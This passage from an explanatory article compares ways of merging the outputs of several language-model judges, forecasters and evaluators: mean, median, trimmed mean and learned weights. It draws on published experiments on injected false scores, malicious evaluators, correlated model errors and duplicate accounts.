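- Heavy-tailed scores: each attribute gets the correct score plus 10, plus a multiple of a random number from the Cauchy distribution. This distribution produces enormous values so often that its variance is infinite.

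The measure of error was the *root mean square error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. A panel that is one point off on every response has an RMSE of 1, while a panel that is exactly right on three responses out of four and four points off on the other has an RMSE of 2.

Heavy-tailed scores produced by far the largest difference between the mean and the geometric median. On HelpSteer 2, with a 40 per cent chance of failure, a panel with 89 billion parameters in total had an RMSE of about 4,951 under the mean and 9.2 under the geometric median. With random extremes and a 30 per cent chance of failure, a smaller panel had an RMSE of about 1.45 under the mean and 1.18 under the geometric median. With zeros and inverted scores, the RMSEs under the two rules differed by at most about 0.3 at every failure rate. The coordinate-wise median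 did about as well as the geometric median on every type of failure except random extremes, where it did worse.

### Scores far outside the scale

The figure of 4,951 depends on scores outside the rating scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Only about 5 to 8 per cent of the heavy-tailed scores for any one attribute would fall within that range, and the chance that all five scores in a list would is a few in a million. A program that rejected any list with an out-of-range score would therefore catch almost all of these failures before merging, whichever merging rule it used.

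The size of the gap also depends partly on chance. Because the Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, the mean's RMSE depends mostly on the few largest random numbers in the test. This fits the results, in which the mean's error ranged from ten to a thousand times the geometric median's across the three collections.

An RMSE of 9.2 is itself a failure on a scale from 0 to 4. A program that ignored the judges and always answered 2 could never be more than two points off. The geometric median did so badly because a 40 per cent chance of failure per judge often leaves a panel of three with a wrong majority. The probability that at least two of the three fail is

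3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

If the error was negligible on the other 65 per cent of responses, an RMSE of 9.2 implies a typical error of about 15.5 points on these 35 per cent. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric median cannot withstand two failures out of three.

Adding members to a panel makes a wrong majority less likely if the members fail independently, but it helps much more when failures are rare.

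| Chance that each judge fails | Wrong majority among 3 | Among 5 | Among 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If each judge has a 10 per cent chance of failing, going from three judges to nine makes a wrong majority about thirty times less likely, but only a quarter less likely if that chance is 40 per cent. The breakdown point applies to the share of judges that fail on a particular response, which can be well above the average failure rate.

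Acharya and colleagues also varied the size of the panel from one judge to four, using the other three kinds of false score. The geometric median's error fell sharply as the panel grew to three judges and barely changed with a fourth. They attribute this leveling off to similarities between the judges' errors. But adding a fourth judge also doesn't increase the number of wrong judges the median can tolerate.

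### False scores within the scale

The result for random extremes is better evidence for the geometric median, because these scores are all within the permitted range, so a range check would not find them. With the same three judges (38 billion parameters in total) and the same false scores, the geometric median had an RMSE of 1.18, 19 per cent below the mean's.

Acharya and colleagues emphasise that this panel did better than Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, which had an RMSE of 1.55 under the same 30 per cent chance of failure. Any panel has an advantage here, because a single judge's failure cannot be offset by other judges' scores. The panel's mean had an RMSE of 1.45, so about a quarter of the improvement came from using three judges and the rest from using the geometric median.

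The choice of rule made little difference for zeros and inverted scores, even though they are just as wrong as random extremes. Acharya and colleagues explain that such scores can leave the panel's mean unchanged on a bounded scale. But they also say that this requires the false score to lie at the middle of the scale, and zero is at the end.

A simple model gives a better explanation. Suppose that the honest judges are exactly right and every failed judge gives the same score, D points from the truth. If one judge of three fails, the mean is off by D/3 and both kinds of median are exactly right. If two fail, the mean is off by 2D/3 and the medians are off by the full D. When each judge fails with probability r, the average squared errors are

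mean: D² × (r² + r(1 − r)/3)

median: D² × (3r² − 2r³).

These are equal at r = 1/6, and the median is better only when judges fail less often than that. In a panel of nine, by the same calculation, the crossover is at about 32 per cent. Most of the rates in the test were above 1/6, where the median's advantage with one wrong judge does not make up for its larger errors with two. The judges' ordinary errors also make the difference harder to see.

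The comparison between the median and the mean depends on the measure of error. RMSE penalises one large error more than several small ones of the same total size, and the median's errors in this model are rare but large. An operator who only wants a nearly right result as often as possible would still choose the median. With r at 30 per cent, the median is exactly right on 78 per cent of responses and the mean on 34 per cent.

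Acharya and colleagues also tested replacement scores that were imprecise but not biased. Each was the correct score plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.8, cut off at the ends of the scale. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replacements grew, which means the replacements were closer to the reference than the judges' real scores. The mean did slightly better than the others, as theory predicts for errors of this kind. On panels with no false scores, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4 per cent higher than the mean's.

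### Failures that nobody injected

All these false scores were artificial, and the researchers chose how often they occurred. Unreadable output was the main natural failure that Acharya and colleagues measured. Most judges rarely produced it, and none did on UltraFeedback, but Gemma-4B, the smallest judge, produced it on 33 per cent of HelpSteer 3. The other twelve judges averaged about 0.9 per cent on that dataset.

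The median copes much better with natural failure rates like these than with the higher injected rates. Suppose that Gemma-4B joins two judges that each fail 0.9 per cent of the time, and that the failures are independent. At least one of the three then fails in 34 per cent of cases, but two or more fail in only 0.6 per cent. The median would resist nearly every failure, while a false score would enter the mean in about a third of cases. However, the program can detect a parsing failure and either leave that judge out or ask it again. Acharya and colleagues left such cases out when they tested panels without injected errors.

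Sycophantic judges and judges that confuse one attribute with another give no such signal. The test does not measure how often these failures occur or how much the median helps against them. Acharya and colleagues call a large test on natural failures the most important next step. They used only one version of the scoring instructions, so the results do not cover failures that depend on prompt wording.

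*DLawBench* (2026), a test of how language models conduct legal consultations, takes the median of real scores from three judges and reports how 168,383 results would change under the mean. The largest changes were in the scores for which questions a model asks the client and how well it resolves the legal issues, two categories that depend heavily on professional judgement. In both, more than half the results would move by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, for example, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. The choice of rule therefore matters even when nobody has tampered with the scores. But the comparison doesn't show which rule is more accurate, because there are no correct scores to check against.

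### Evaluators in decentralised networks

In a decentralised inference network, independent operators earn money by answering users' requests with language models run on their own computers. Other operators run evaluators, programs that score the answers. Payment depends on the score, so an evaluator's operator can profit by lying, for instance by giving high scores to a partner's answers.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, simulated such a network. Five language models produced 2,000 answers to question-answering and summarisation tasks. Five evaluators, all much simpler than an AI judge, scored how closely each answer matched a reference answer. The researchers approximated each answer's true quality by its word overlap with the reference.

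One evaluator was badly wrong even though no one had attacked it. Its scores had a correlation of −0.49 with the quality measure, so it tended to rate better answers lower.

| Merging rule | Correlation, all tasks | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Median | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |

The median did much better than the mean on question answering, where the faulty evaluator's correlation was −0.64. On summarisation that evaluator's correlation was close to zero, and the choice between median and mean mattered little. The question-answering result is perhaps the clearest example here of a natural fault that the median corrects. The best single evaluator did slightly better than the median, with a correlation of 0.754, but an operator without reference answers would not know which evaluator to trust.

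Tian and colleagues then made some evaluators malicious. For each answer, the network drew three of the five evaluators at random and merged their scores. The paper gives detailed figures only for four malicious evaluators out of five, so at least two of any three drawn were malicious. When the malicious evaluators lowered their scores, the average payment to the language models' operators fell by 52.1 per cent under the mean and 57.2 per cent under the median. When they raised their scores, it rose by 39.3 per cent under the mean and 44.9 per cent under the median. The median did slightly worse because it follows the malicious majority, while the mean still gives some weight to the honest evaluator whenever the network draws it.

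The median did better when the four malicious evaluators added random errors in both directions. Average payments changed by 0.5 per cent under the median and 1.1 per cent under the mean. Even a large majority of wrong evaluators may do little harm to the average if their errors are not all in the same direction.

Drawing only some of the evaluators can also let a malicious minority control the median. If two of the five are malicious, both appear in a random group of three 30 per cent of the time, and they then outnumber the third evaluator. Using all five for every answer would prevent this but require more computing.

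Tian and colleagues also tried a weighted mean that increases an evaluator's weight when it agrees with the merged score and reduces it when it does not. Against evaluators that raised or lowered their scores, this method performed almost exactly like the plain mean. An evaluator gained weight whenever it was within 5 points of the merged score on a 10-point scale, so most evaluators could reach the maximum weight, whether honest or not. Dishonest evaluators also influence the merged score, which makes it a poor standard for detecting them.

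*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes a network in which language models evaluate several answers and choose the best. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, and the network merges the scores with the geometric median. In the simulated attack, malicious evaluators give full marks to their partners' answers and zero to all others.

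In this attack, scores within the permitted range can change which answer the network chooses. Suppose that three honest evaluators give a good answer 16 on every criterion and a bad answer 8, while two malicious ones give the good answer 0 and the bad answer 20. The good answer's mean is 9.6 and the bad answer's is 12.8, so a network using the mean would choose the bad answer. The medians are still 16 and 8, so a network using the median would choose the good one. If only one of the five evaluators were malicious, the good answer would also have the higher mean, 12.8 to 10.4.

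### Falsely low probabilities

An attacker may also want a panel to miss something, such as an intrusion into a computer network. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, tested panels of ten models in which some members always reported a low probability, and measured the share of real events that the panels missed. Most of Wang's experiments use conventional classifiers, not language models, but the problem of merging outputs is the same.

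| Attackers among ten | Median | Trimmed mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.215 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.314 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.926 | 0.845 | 0.646 |

With three attackers, the median misses more than twice as many events as with none, even though the attackers are well short of half the panel. If the three attackers give the lowest answers, the two middle answers are the second and third lowest of the seven honest ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the panel therefore misses any event to which three of the honest models give less than 0.5.

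With five attackers, the median is the midpoint between an attacker's answer and the lowest honest one. If the attackers report 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, the panel detects an event only when all five honest models give it a probability above 0.99. This would explain why the median missed nearly every event.

Neither of Wang's two tests with attackers includes the plain mean, so they do not show whether the median is better than the mean. Which is better depends on how the honest models disagree. Suppose three attackers report 0.01 and all seven honest models report 0.65. The median is 0.65 and detects the event, while the mean is 0.46 and misses it. But if four honest models report 0.99 and the other three report 0.4, the mean is 0.52 and detects the event, while the median is 0.4 and misses it.

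The learned-weight rule uses past cases with known outcomes to weight each model by how much worse the panel's predictions would be without it. The rule missed fewer events than the median even without attackers, so only part of its lead comes from resisting them. Between zero and three attackers, its miss rate rose by 0.093, compared with 0.152 for the median. Wang's default settings also penalize a missed event ten times as heavily as a false alarm. A rule that learns from this penalty may raise more false alarms, which the table does not count.

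In the second test, on records of network traffic, the median did much better. It missed 1.2 per cent of intrusions without attackers, 3.5 per cent with four attackers out of ten and 26.8 per cent with five. The honest models probably agreed more closely here, which leaves a minority less room to move the median. Wang measured an average correlation of 0.98 between the answers of five models in a similar panel on the same data.

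With five attackers, the learned weights missed 1.6 per cent of intrusions. With a majority of six attackers that reported the opposite of their actual estimates, the learned weights missed 1.7 per cent, while the median missed 97.3 per cent. The one-half limit does not apply here to the learned weights, which also depend on each model's past performance. But when all six attackers reported 0.01 instead, every rule missed every intrusion.

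Wang's only test with language models had no attackers. It combined four conventional classifiers with four versions of DeepSeek V4-Pro, each with a different prompt, to identify intrusions in 700 cases. The mean was right 75.3 per cent of the time and the median 75.4 per cent, a difference of about one case. The learned weights were right 77.3 per cent of the time and missed 29.6 per cent of intrusions, compared with 38.4 per cent for the median. But they raised a false alarm on 13.1 per cent of harmless traffic, compared with 5.2 per cent for both the mean and the median.

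## What the median costs when nobody is badly wrong

If every contributor is honest, the median is usually less accurate than the mean. Suppose that n models make independent errors that follow a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation σ. The variance of their mean is σ²/n. In a large panel, the variance of their median is about

πσ²/(2n),

which is 57 per cent larger.

The influence function explains the difference. In a large panel, the variance of the result is roughly the average squared influence of one answer, divided by n. For the mean, that average is σ². For the median, every answer has an influence of either +1.25σ or −1.25σ, so the average is about 1.57σ².

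The *relative efficiency* of the median is the mean's variance divided by the median's. In a large panel it is 2/π, or about 0.64, so a median of 100 models is about as precise as a mean of 64. The loss is smaller in small panels.

| Panel size | Relative efficiency of the median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| Very large | 0.64 |

Panels with an even number of models do better than their odd-sized neighbours because their median averages the two middle answers instead of using one. Adding a fourth model to a panel of three cuts the variance by a third, although it doesn't increase the number of wrong answers the median can tolerate. A fifth model raises that number from one to two but cuts the variance by only 4 per cent.

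The nine-model panel's answers have a standard deviation of about 5, so the mean is typically off by 1.7 units and the median by 2.0. The median's squared error is therefore about 1.4 higher on average. A misplaced decimal point that turns 108 into 1,080 moves the mean by 108 units, which is 11,664 when squared. If such a slip happens more than once in about 8,500 questions, the median has the lower average squared error. A mistake of 90 units moves the mean by only 10, so it would have to happen more than about once in 70 questions for the median to have the lower error.

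### Tukey's mixture

These figures assume normal errors. In general, the median's variance in a large panel is 1/(4n f(m)²), where f(m) is again the density of answers at the median. This is three times the mean's variance if the answers are spread evenly over an interval, and half the mean's variance if they follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails.

Small departures from the normal distribution can reverse the order. In *A Survey of Sampling from Contaminated Distributions* (1960), the statistician John Tukey considered a mixture in which most answers have a standard deviation of σ and a share ε have a standard deviation of 3σ. All the answers centre on the truth, so no contributor is wrong in the sense used so far, though some are less precise than others.

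The mean's variance depends on the average of the two kinds of variance, (1 − ε)σ² + 9εσ², so it is

(1 + 8ε)σ²/n.

The median's variance depends on the density at the centre, where the imprecise answers are only a third as dense as the others. The density there falls by a factor of 1 − 2ε/3, and the variance becomes

πσ²/(2n(1 − 2ε/3)²).

The two are equal when ε is almost exactly 10 per cent.

| Share of imprecise answers | Variance of the mean (in units of σ²/n) | Variance of the median |
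|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2.09 |

An operator could easily miss a mixture like this. About two thirds of the imprecise answers lie within 3σ of the centre, as do nearly all the precise ones. If a tenth of the answers are imprecise, only about 3 per cent of all answers fall outside that range.

### Skewed answers

A larger panel reduces random error, but the median can also have errors that adding contributors won't fix. For example, when the answers are skewed, the median and the mean estimate different quantities.

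Suppose a company wants to know the expected cost of a building project, and each run of a model simulates one way the project could go and returns the cost. Most overruns are modest and a few are enormous. Analysts often describe such costs with a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost is normally distributed. If that logarithm has standard deviation σ, the expected, or mean, cost is e^(σ²/2) times the median. With σ = 1 and a median of $100,000, the expected cost is about $165,000. If the company budgets the median for each of a hundred such projects, it should expect to run short by about $6.5 million.

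This doesn't always make the mean the better choice, even for estimating an expected cost. With three runs, the mean's typical error (root mean square) is larger, at about $125,000 compared with about $103,000 for the median, because a single enormous overrun can throw the mean far off. With nine runs the two are about equal, at $72,000 and $73,000. With 100 runs, the mean's error falls to $22,000 but the median's falls only to $65,000, since nearly all of the median's remaining error is the gap between the median cost and the expected cost.

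In other cases, the median is right and the mean is too high. Suppose the project is finished and has a single true cost, and models are as likely to double that figure as to halve it. The answers are just as lopsided, but now the median centres on the true cost, and the mean of many answers overshoots it by 65 per cent if σ = 1. So the operator has to know whether the answers differ because the outcome is uncertain or because the models make errors. Metaculus largely avoids this question on numeric forecasts because each bot submits a whole distribution. The mean of the averaged distribution is the average of the bots' own means, so it reflects long tails in full, although one absurd distribution can still shift it.

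### The informed outlier

The median can also discard the one contributor that is right. Suppose eight models put the probability of a merger at 0.1, while the ninth has retrieved this morning's announcement and gives 0.95. The median is 0.1, the same as if the ninth model had also given 0.1. The mean is 0.19, which is better but still far too low.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) makes this point about systems in which each model receives a different part of the evidence. An honest model in such a system can be an outlier because it saw something the others did not. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether such an outlier is informed or mistaken.

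A milder version of the problem occurs when a few skilled contributors share a panel with many weaker ones. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that teams of more than ten bots did worse than smaller ones, with the decline levelling off at around 50. The added bots were not necessarily broken, but they outnumbered the better forecasters, and neither the median nor an unweighted mean adjusts for skill.

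One remedy is to examine the reasons behind the forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten language-model agents search the news independently and each give a probability. The paper compares the Brier scores of three ways of having a supervisor model combine the results, using questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. The plain mean scored 0.1140.

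In one version, the supervisor read all ten forecasts and wrote its own. This scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, and the researchers found from its written reasoning that it gave outliers too much weight. In the second version, the supervisor picked the best of the ten forecasts, which scored worse still, at 0.1191. In the third, it listed the points on which the forecasts disagreed and searched for evidence to settle them. Its new forecast replaced the mean only when it reported high confidence in the change. This scored 0.1125.

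The third method gives an informed outlier a fair chance, because the supervisor can check the announcement that the ninth model found. Checking can also catch a mistaken outlier. The measured gain is only 0.0015, which is less than the 0.0017 difference between the report's two figures for an unmerged forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199.

### Mean and median in AI forecasting

Alur and colleagues also compared the simple rules on sets of ten forecasts.

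| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |

The median came out slightly ahead, but the three merging rules are too close to separate. A gap of about this size is consistent with a relative efficiency of 0.72 for a panel of ten. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance between runs, so the improvement from 0.1182 to 0.1140 implies that this variance was about 0.0047. About 0.00047 of it remains in the mean and, if the runs vary normally, about 0.00065 in the median. The median should therefore score about 0.0002 worse, a difference that chance can easily outweigh. Nearly all of the remaining score comes from the uncertainty of the events and from errors the runs share, and the choice between mean and median barely affects either.

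The researchers found that language models tend to hedge towards 0.5, so they corrected the mean forecast by multiplying its log odds by √3, which turns 0.7 into 0.81. This improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a gain about thirty times the difference between the mean's score and the median's.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give more evidence in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* that the median removes variation between runs. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and five versions of it they had trained to forecast, on 965 questions about news events. For all six models, the median of five runs beat the runs' average score by 1.6 to 3.9 per cent. The untrained model's score improved most, from 0.1861 to 0.1788. They did not test the mean, but if the runs are normally distributed, the mean of five would have scored about 0.178, slightly better than the median.

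The loss of accuracy is similarly small with AI judges. On the three-judge panels without false scores, Acharya and colleagues found that the geometric median's error typically differed from the mean's by 0.9 per cent and was at most 6.4 per cent higher. For single scores with independent normal errors, the error of a median of three would be 16 per cent higher than the mean's. The observed difference is smaller partly because the judges share some errors, which neither the median nor the mean removes.

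The median trailed the mean by a much larger margin in Douven's test of fifteen different models without internet access. Douven used 94 yes/no questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. The mean also did better when Douven split the models into large commercial ones and small ones that can run locally.

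Both scores are poor, since answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25. The models' answers seem to have contained little signal. Their mean was on the right side of 0.5 for 51 per cent of the questions, and it ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance. The mean's lower confidence is therefore a likelier explanation for its better score than Douven's suggestion that it captures more of the signal. When models give extreme answers on both sides, their mean is usually nearer to 0.5 than their median, and a cautious forecast is penalised less when it is wrong. Averaging log odds, which tends to give more extreme results, did worse than the median.

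Two rules that learned from 160 earlier questions how to combine the models did better than both the mean and the median. A logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Only the logistic regression beat a constant 0.5, by a small margin. It was closer to the outcome than the mean on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead over the mean came from large gains on some of them.

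Peng and colleagues found a clearer benefit from learned weights in a much larger test. They formed 1,121 pairs from 70 forecasting models, leaving out the best model in each comparison group, and learned the weights on half of the data. On the other half, the weighted forecast beat the simple mean for 949 pairs. It matched or beat the group's best single model for 28.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 6.2 per cent for the simple mean. The median of two forecasts is the same as their mean, so these results also apply to the median.

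Part of the gain may come from correcting forecasts that are too high, because the weights need not add up to 1. In one group, the best pair had weights of 0.45 and 0.23, which makes the result about a third lower than a weighted average. But this correction does not explain the whole gain. When each of the weaker models was rescaled individually, the best of them matched the best pair in only 2 of 16 groups. Some questions also had several related parts, and the random split could put parts of the same question in both halves. This is a more serious concern, because it may have made the learned weights look better than they were.

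The comparison included the median for panels of three to five models. Adding models did not reliably improve the median or the other fixed rules, and learned weights were among the best methods at every panel size.

A median can still be good enough without any training. Douven recounts that in 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of twelve language models' forecasts on 31 questions from a live tournament, and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. They did not try other ways of merging the forecasts. The median was still in use in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, where the highest-placed open-source bot, which came 11th out of 173, took the median of several models by default.

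### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest answers and averages the rest, is a compromise between the two rules. It tolerates k wrong contributors. Suppose at most k answers are wrong and one of them survives the trimming. The k highest answers, which were dropped, are all at least as high as this one, and at most k − 1 of them can be wrong, so at least one honest answer is as high or higher. By the same argument, at least one honest answer is as low or lower. Every averaged answer therefore lies within the range of the honest ones. But if k + 1 contributors submit the same enormous number, one of their answers survives and can move the result without limit.

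When 1,000 replaces the two lowest answers on the nine-model panel, the sorted list is 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108, 1,000 and 1,000. With k = 2, the rule drops 97, 99 and both wrong answers, and the result is

(100 + 101 + 103 + 105 + 108) / 5 = 103.4.

For each k, the table shows the result, the rule's efficiency for normal errors, and the chance that more than k models fail on the same question if each fails independently 10 per cent of the time.

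| k | Relative efficiency | Chance of more than k failures | Result with two answers of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 1.00 | 61% | 301.4 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 23% | 230.9 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 5% | 103.4 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.8% | 103 |
| 4 (median) | 0.67 | 0.09% | 103 |

In a panel of nine, dropping the two highest and two lowest answers (k = 2) loses 13 per cent of the mean's efficiency, while taking the median loses 33 per cent. In Tukey's mixture, when a tenth of the answers are imprecise, the mean and the median of a large panel both have a variance of 1.80σ²/n. Dropping the same share of answers, two ninths from each end, reduces it to about 1.37σ²/n.

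With a trimmed mean, however, the operator must choose k before knowing how many contributors will fail. Acharya and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring the geometric median, which has no such setting. If a third answer on the nine-model panel becomes 1,000 and k is still 2, the trimmed mean rises to 283.4 but the median only to 105. Past failure rates can guide the choice of k if the models fail independently, but an attacker who knows k can distort the result by controlling k + 1 contributors.

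## Shared errors, duplicate identities and unequal weights

The failure chances given for the trimmed mean assume that models fail independently. The median's guarantee holds without that assumption, but only on questions where fewer than half the answers are wrong. Nine generally good models will still produce a wrong median on any question that five of them get wrong in the same direction.

A wrong majority can arise even when most models are reliable most of the time. Models can share an error, or one operator can enter many copies of a model. Unequal weights can give a few models most of the influence, and models that receive each other's answers can change their own in response.

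### Common failures

Suppose each of nine models is wrong on 20 per cent of yes/no questions. If they fail independently, five or more are wrong together on 2 per cent of questions. If they always fail on the same questions, the figure is 20 per cent, and the median is no better than a single model.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a simple mixture of the two cases, in which every model gets some questions wrong and the models fail independently on the rest. If all nine models are wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions, and each is wrong on 20 per cent overall, a majority is wrong on 5.7 per cent. Adding more models brings this closer to 5 per cent but never below it.

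When the models estimate a quantity, the direction of their errors also matters. If three of the nine models answer far too high and two far too low, the median is still one of the four reasonable answers. The median is more vulnerable when several models make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often that happens. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42 per cent on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13 per cent, and 60 per cent on the second, where it would give 33 per cent.

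Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and more accurate models agreed more even after controlling for both. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this last effect, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If the rest is real, an operator who picks the most accurate models for a panel also tends to pick models with similar errors.

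### Effective panel size

If every answer has variance σ² and every pair of answers has correlation γ, the sum of N answers contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of γσ². The variance of the mean is therefore σ²(1 + (N − 1)γ)/N. The *effective panel size* is the number of independent contributors whose mean would have the same variance:

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ).

However large the panel, this never exceeds 1/γ.

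| Correlation γ | 3 contributors | 9 contributors | 13 contributors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 | none |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The last two rows use the correlations that Acharya and colleagues measured between their 13 judges' scores, which were 0.49 on both HelpSteer collections and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. By this measure, any number of such judges is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

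These figures probably overstate the problem. Accurate judges give similar scores because they recognise the same good and bad responses, but the formula should use the correlation between their errors. Acharya and colleagues also measured whether judges tend to come within a given distance of the reference score on the same responses, which is closer to a correlation between errors. That correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, so a panel of three is still worth only about 1.5 independent judges.

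The formula concerns variance and does not change the breakdown point. The median of nine runs of one model tolerates four unreadable outputs, however similar the runs are, but correlation changes how often five of the nine are wrong at once. Acharya and colleagues prove a similar result for the geometric median, where correlation does not change the limit on the damage but lowers the guaranteed probability that enough judges are close to the truth. They concede that this probability guarantee is of no practical use when three judges count as only 1.5 independent ones.

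Correlation also reduces the accuracy the median loses relative to the mean, because the shared part of the error affects both equally. For nine models with normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.49, the median's variance is only about 5 per cent larger than the mean's, compared with 50 per cent when the errors are independent.

The correlations between pairs of models' errors do not determine how often a majority is wrong. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all yes/no questions, and no pair of models has correlated errors. If the errors are fully independent, at least two models are wrong on half the questions. But suppose instead that there are four equally common patterns of error, one where all three models are wrong and three where a different model is the only one wrong. Every pair is still uncorrelated, but a majority is wrong on only a quarter of the questions.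 If the four patterns are one where no model is wrong and three where a different pair is wrong, the pairs are again uncorrelated, and a majority is wrong on three quarters.

Chen makes the same point about questions that every model gets wrong, where no vote can recover the right answer. All 67 models in one test missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Two statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 and 2.3 per cent. The count of 17 is small, but Chen found the same kind of gap on harder mathematics problems and on programming tasks. When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions without answer options, every model failed on ten of them. With multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly, probably because one model among dozens can guess right.

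### Panels of judges and forecasters

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of these they all gave the same wrong answer.

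The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In a simulation where the same models erred independently, the vote reached about 94 per cent. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the output made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective size to 1.9. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about such sentences, but the effective size was still only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

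In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts from three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give 0.7 to an event that doesn't happen have identical errors even if 0.7 was the best possible forecast. A clearer sign of shared bias is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and taking the median doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasts share.

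### What varied models achieve

Combining models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. A panel with only the best model from each company had an effective size of 1.9, while seven models with the full panel's average correlation would have had 2.1. Kohli attributes this to the best models failing on the same hard questions.

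Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation γ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + γ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20 per cent, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activations whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false claim fell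 only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

Variety seems to help most when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three runs of the best one. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 between runs, and their merged answers were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On competition mathematics, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Chen also formed every possible group of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On average, the majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 2 points on easier questions and 10 points on harder ones.

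An operator therefore does better to choose models by their measured errors than by the company that made them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applied this approach to forecasting and found that five forecasts per question worked best when spread over four models. Grok 4 ranked third for accuracy on its own but was the hardest model to replace, because its errors correlated only weakly with the others'.

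Measuring errors normally requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute. They ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The test misses some shared errors, because two models that both get the comparison backwards will pass it.

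### Duplicate identities

An open tournament or a decentralised network may let anyone contribute, so an attacker can register many accounts. The attacker needs only as many accounts as there are honest contributors to control the median, and each account may cost no more than another call to the same model.

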